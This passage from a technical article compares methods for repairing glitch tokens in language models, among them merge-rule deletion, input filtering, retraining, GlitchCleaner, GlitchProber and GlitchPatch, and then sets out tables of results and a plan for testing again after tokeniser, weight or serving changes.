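Sentences that contained a fragment became between 1.5% and 4.5% longer in tokens. Sun and colleagues also tested five models on six benchmarks and concluded that LiteToken maintains performance. The largest loss was only 1.1 points, but scores fell in 27 of the 30 comparisons, so there is probably a small real cost. (Two scores stayed the same, and the only rise, from 39.4% to 73.0%, looks like a misprint.)

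LiteToken wouldn't remove a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it looks for tokens that longer tokens usually absorb. In the toy corpus, it could remove "rul" but not "zabu".

### Deleting merge rules

A more direct approach is to delete the merge rule that forms each glitch token, so the tokeniser leaves the string in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models. They ran the GlitchQuiz tests on each model's whole vocabulary, deleted the final merge rule of every glitch token, and ran the tests again. The counts of fixed and broken tokens below are calculated from their percentages.

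| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,026 | 29,451 |
| Fixed | about 8,110 (36.8%) | about 11,995 (40.7%) |
| Normal tokens broken | about 10,336 (9.7%) | about 14,183 (6.5%) |
| Glitch tokens after | about 24,250 | about 31,640 |

The repair fixed more than a third of the glitch tokens, but it also broke normal tokens, and both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Llama has 4.8 normal tokens for every glitch token, so breaking 7.6% of the normal ones would have been enough to offset the glitch tokens that were fixed.

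The damage comes from merge rules that several tokens share. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and the model fails the tests on it. LiteToken avoids this problem by splitting tokens only after the tokeniser has finished, so a fragment can still help to build a longer word.

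Deleting more rules to break the strings into even smaller pieces did more damage to normal tokens in both models and didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens. In Qwen, the fix rate rose to 44.2% at the second level and fell to 38.6% at the third, while in Llama it fell and then rose. The best way to split a string seems to depend on the string and the model.

### Filtering inputs

A service can also check for known glitch tokens and reject or rewrite inputs that contain them. The check should use token IDs, since the same string can produce different tokens depending on what comes before it. Filtering works well enough for strings nobody needs. But if a customer asks about "fortawesome", deleting the name removes the subject of the question. Adding a space gives the model a name it can read but changes the text, which could break a program that depends on the exact spelling.

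### Changing the model

Training a model on a token it never learned can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried this repair on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 3,000 questions and answers about repeating strings. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports a much smaller drop on MMLU, from 46.4% to 42.3%, after retraining the same model on glitch tokens. The damage therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model is retrained.

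Three methods make smaller changes. GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues, changes only the embeddings of glitch tokens. It mixes each one with the embeddings of one to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions, and keeps a mixture only if the model then behaves correctly. The edited model takes no extra computation to run. But if the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the edit also changes how the model predicts the token.

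GlitchCleaner leaves the original weights alone and trains a small branch beside some of the later layers. A weight matrix W becomes

W + λAB

where A and B are thin matrices. (The published formula also has a scaling factor, which equals 1 at the chosen settings.) If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while A and B together contain only 32,000. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise.

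Fan and colleagues report that this repaired 86.9% of glitch tokens on average across five models. But they tested the branch on the same tokens and type of prompt they had trained it on, so the figure may partly reflect memorisation. They also call the method lossless, because the branch stays off for prompts without glitch tokens. Yet a single listed token switches it on for the entire prompt, and their list for Gemma 2B has 29,831 tokens, more than a tenth of the vocabulary. Gemma's score on a set of maths problems fell from 11.0% to 9.3%, while its MMLU score rose from 38.1% to 40.3%. Many of the questions in both tests may well have switched the branch on.

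GlitchProber corrects activations while the model runs. It finds neurons in the later layers that are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and neurons that are inactive for all of them. When the input contains a glitch token, it raises the values of the usually active neurons and shrinks those of the usually inactive ones. Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate of 50.1%. On Llama 2, the correction also lowered the MMLU score from 45.3% to 41.7%.

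### Substituting other tokens for the same text

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. It runs after the tokeniser has finished and changes neither the tokeniser nor the model. For example, "infrastructure" stays a single token, and GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only when it is a token in the tokeniser's final output.

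To find a replacement, the method builds a graph whose nodes are the positions between the string's bytes. Each normal token that matches part of the string connects two positions, and any path from the start of the string to the end is a possible replacement. The path can use any normal token in the vocabulary, including ones that played no part in building the glitch token. Restricting the search to the token's own merge history cut Qwen's fix rate from 87.5% to 73.8%.

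There can be too many routes to test them all, so GlitchPatch first ranks them by a rough estimate of risk:

risk = failure rates of the pieces + 0.5 × failure rates of neighbouring pairs + 0.02 × number of added tokens

It estimates the failure rates from three short prompts for each piece and each pair. Including the pairs helps to catch failures like those of the improbable bigrams. The eight routes with the lowest risk go on to fuller tests:

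1. A route must pass three check prompts, one each for repetition, spelling and counting.
2. Twelve selection prompts then compare it with the original token.
3. The best route must pass four calibration prompts that played no part in choosing it.

The score from the selection prompts is

score = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed before − 0.02 × added tokens / 8

and it has to exceed 0.05. Suppose the model passed eight of the twelve prompts with the original token. A two-token replacement that fixes three of the four failures and breaks nothing scores about 0.25, so it qualifies. If it also breaks one prompt that used to work, the score drops to just below zero and GlitchPatch rejects it.

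If the best route fails calibration, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the second-best route. With enough attempts, some route would probably pass by luck, and the calibration prompts would no longer be an independent test. The final evaluation uses the GlitchQuiz prompts, whose wording differs from all the earlier ones. In Qwen, 89.2% of glitch tokens received a replacement and 87.5% passed this evaluation, so few of the replacements worked only on the prompts used to select them. Another 5% of glitch tokens had no possible route, mostly because they were already single bytes or very short.

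### How the repairs compare

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on ten models, which together have about 1.58 million normal tokens. For the accuracy column, they drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models. For each token, the model had to answer a question about something with that name, copy a sentence containing the token, and complete a program that used it as a name.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Accuracy on the three tasks | Added response time |
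|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 45.2% | – |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 46.8% | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 51.9% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 57.9% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 67.8% | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch has a zero in the table because it passes any prompt without a listed token to the model unchanged. The answers to those prompts therefore can't get worse. This advantage is small, since even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000.

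GlitchPatch can still cause regressions in prompts that do contain a listed token. Across four standard benchmarks, 489 test items triggered a replacement, which changed five answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Some risk of regression is unavoidable with such a broad definition of a glitch token, because the patch also replaces tokens that fail only at counting and may work well in ordinary use.

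Tang and colleagues chose that definition themselves, and GlitchPatch selects its replacements using the same three tasks that later measure its success. But failures at counting don't explain the result on their own. With only repetition failures included, GlitchPatch still fixed 82.2% of glitch tokens, compared with 68.3% for GlitchCleaner. The three practical tasks are better evidence, because GlitchPatch didn't use them to choose replacements. Accuracy on them rose by 22.6 points, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. Some of those names may be obscure, so it's hard to say how much of the problem remains without scores for equally obscure names made of normal tokens.

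The older methods might also do better with a different setup. GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber both had much higher repair rates in their developers' own tests, which used different models and prompts. Speed also depends on the implementation. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of GlitchProber cut a model's output from 66 tokens a second to 12, a far bigger slowdown than the 9% in the table.

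Glitch tokens have also been linked to unsafe output, and repairing them reduced it in Tang and colleagues' tests.

For someone running a model with fixed weights, GlitchPatch looks like the best of these options on current evidence. It requires control over the token IDs that reach the model, so a customer who can only send text to a closed model can't use it. It also changes only the input, so the model can still write a glitch token in its answer.

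### Testing again after a change

A repair can stop working when something around it changes. The tests to repeat depend on what changed.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser, or the library that runs it | The round-trip check on every token, and a comparison of old and new token numbers for a fixed set of texts |
| Weights, including any fine-tuning | The search for suspect tokens, the prompts that confirm them, and the tests on normal tokens |
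| System prompt | Known failures and ordinary control strings, with the complete new prompt and every reasoning setting in use |
| Serving software | Identical requests on the old and new systems, with a check of the token numbers that reach the model |

If a tokeniser change alters the token numbers, the tests for changed weights are also necessary. GlitchPatch's replacements are specific to one tokeniser and one set of weights, so changing either means rebuilding the list. Fine-tuning might teach the model to handle a token that used to fail, or make it worse at handling one of the pieces that replaced that token. Rebuilding took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight A100 graphics chips, so there is little reason to keep an old list.

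Changing the system prompt doesn't change the tokeniser or weights, but it can change whether a fault appears, as it did with Claude Opus 5. New serving software can remove a repair without warning. If an update skips the step that replaces tokens, the model will still answer most requests normally, and only a test containing a listed token will reveal the problem.

Standard benchmarks are a poor test of the repair. Only 1.5% of the items in Tang and colleagues' four benchmarks triggered a replacement, so the average score would barely change even if the repair failed completely. Testing the repaired tokens directly makes more sense, both in realistic sentences and in requests to repeat them.

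The developer also needs to test on material that wasn't used in the repair. For a trained branch like GlitchCleaner, the developer can leave some glitch tokens out of training and check whether the branch helps with those too. GlitchPatch only helps with tokens that have their own replacements, so the developer should hold back prompts and tasks instead. Once results on a held-back set have influenced the choice of repair, the next round of testing needs a new set.

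Passing every test on the old list shows only that the known failures are gone, but a new search may still find others, as happened with the retrained KataGo. After the weights change, a tester should search the whole vocabulary again and include pairs of tokens.

The tester should also test normal tokens, preferably all of them. If that takes too long, a random sample has to be large. At GlitchCleaner's regression rate, the tester would need about 6,600 normal tokens for a 95% chance of finding one that the repair broke. The tester should add every longer token that contains a repaired one, since a small random sample would probably miss "Infrastructure".
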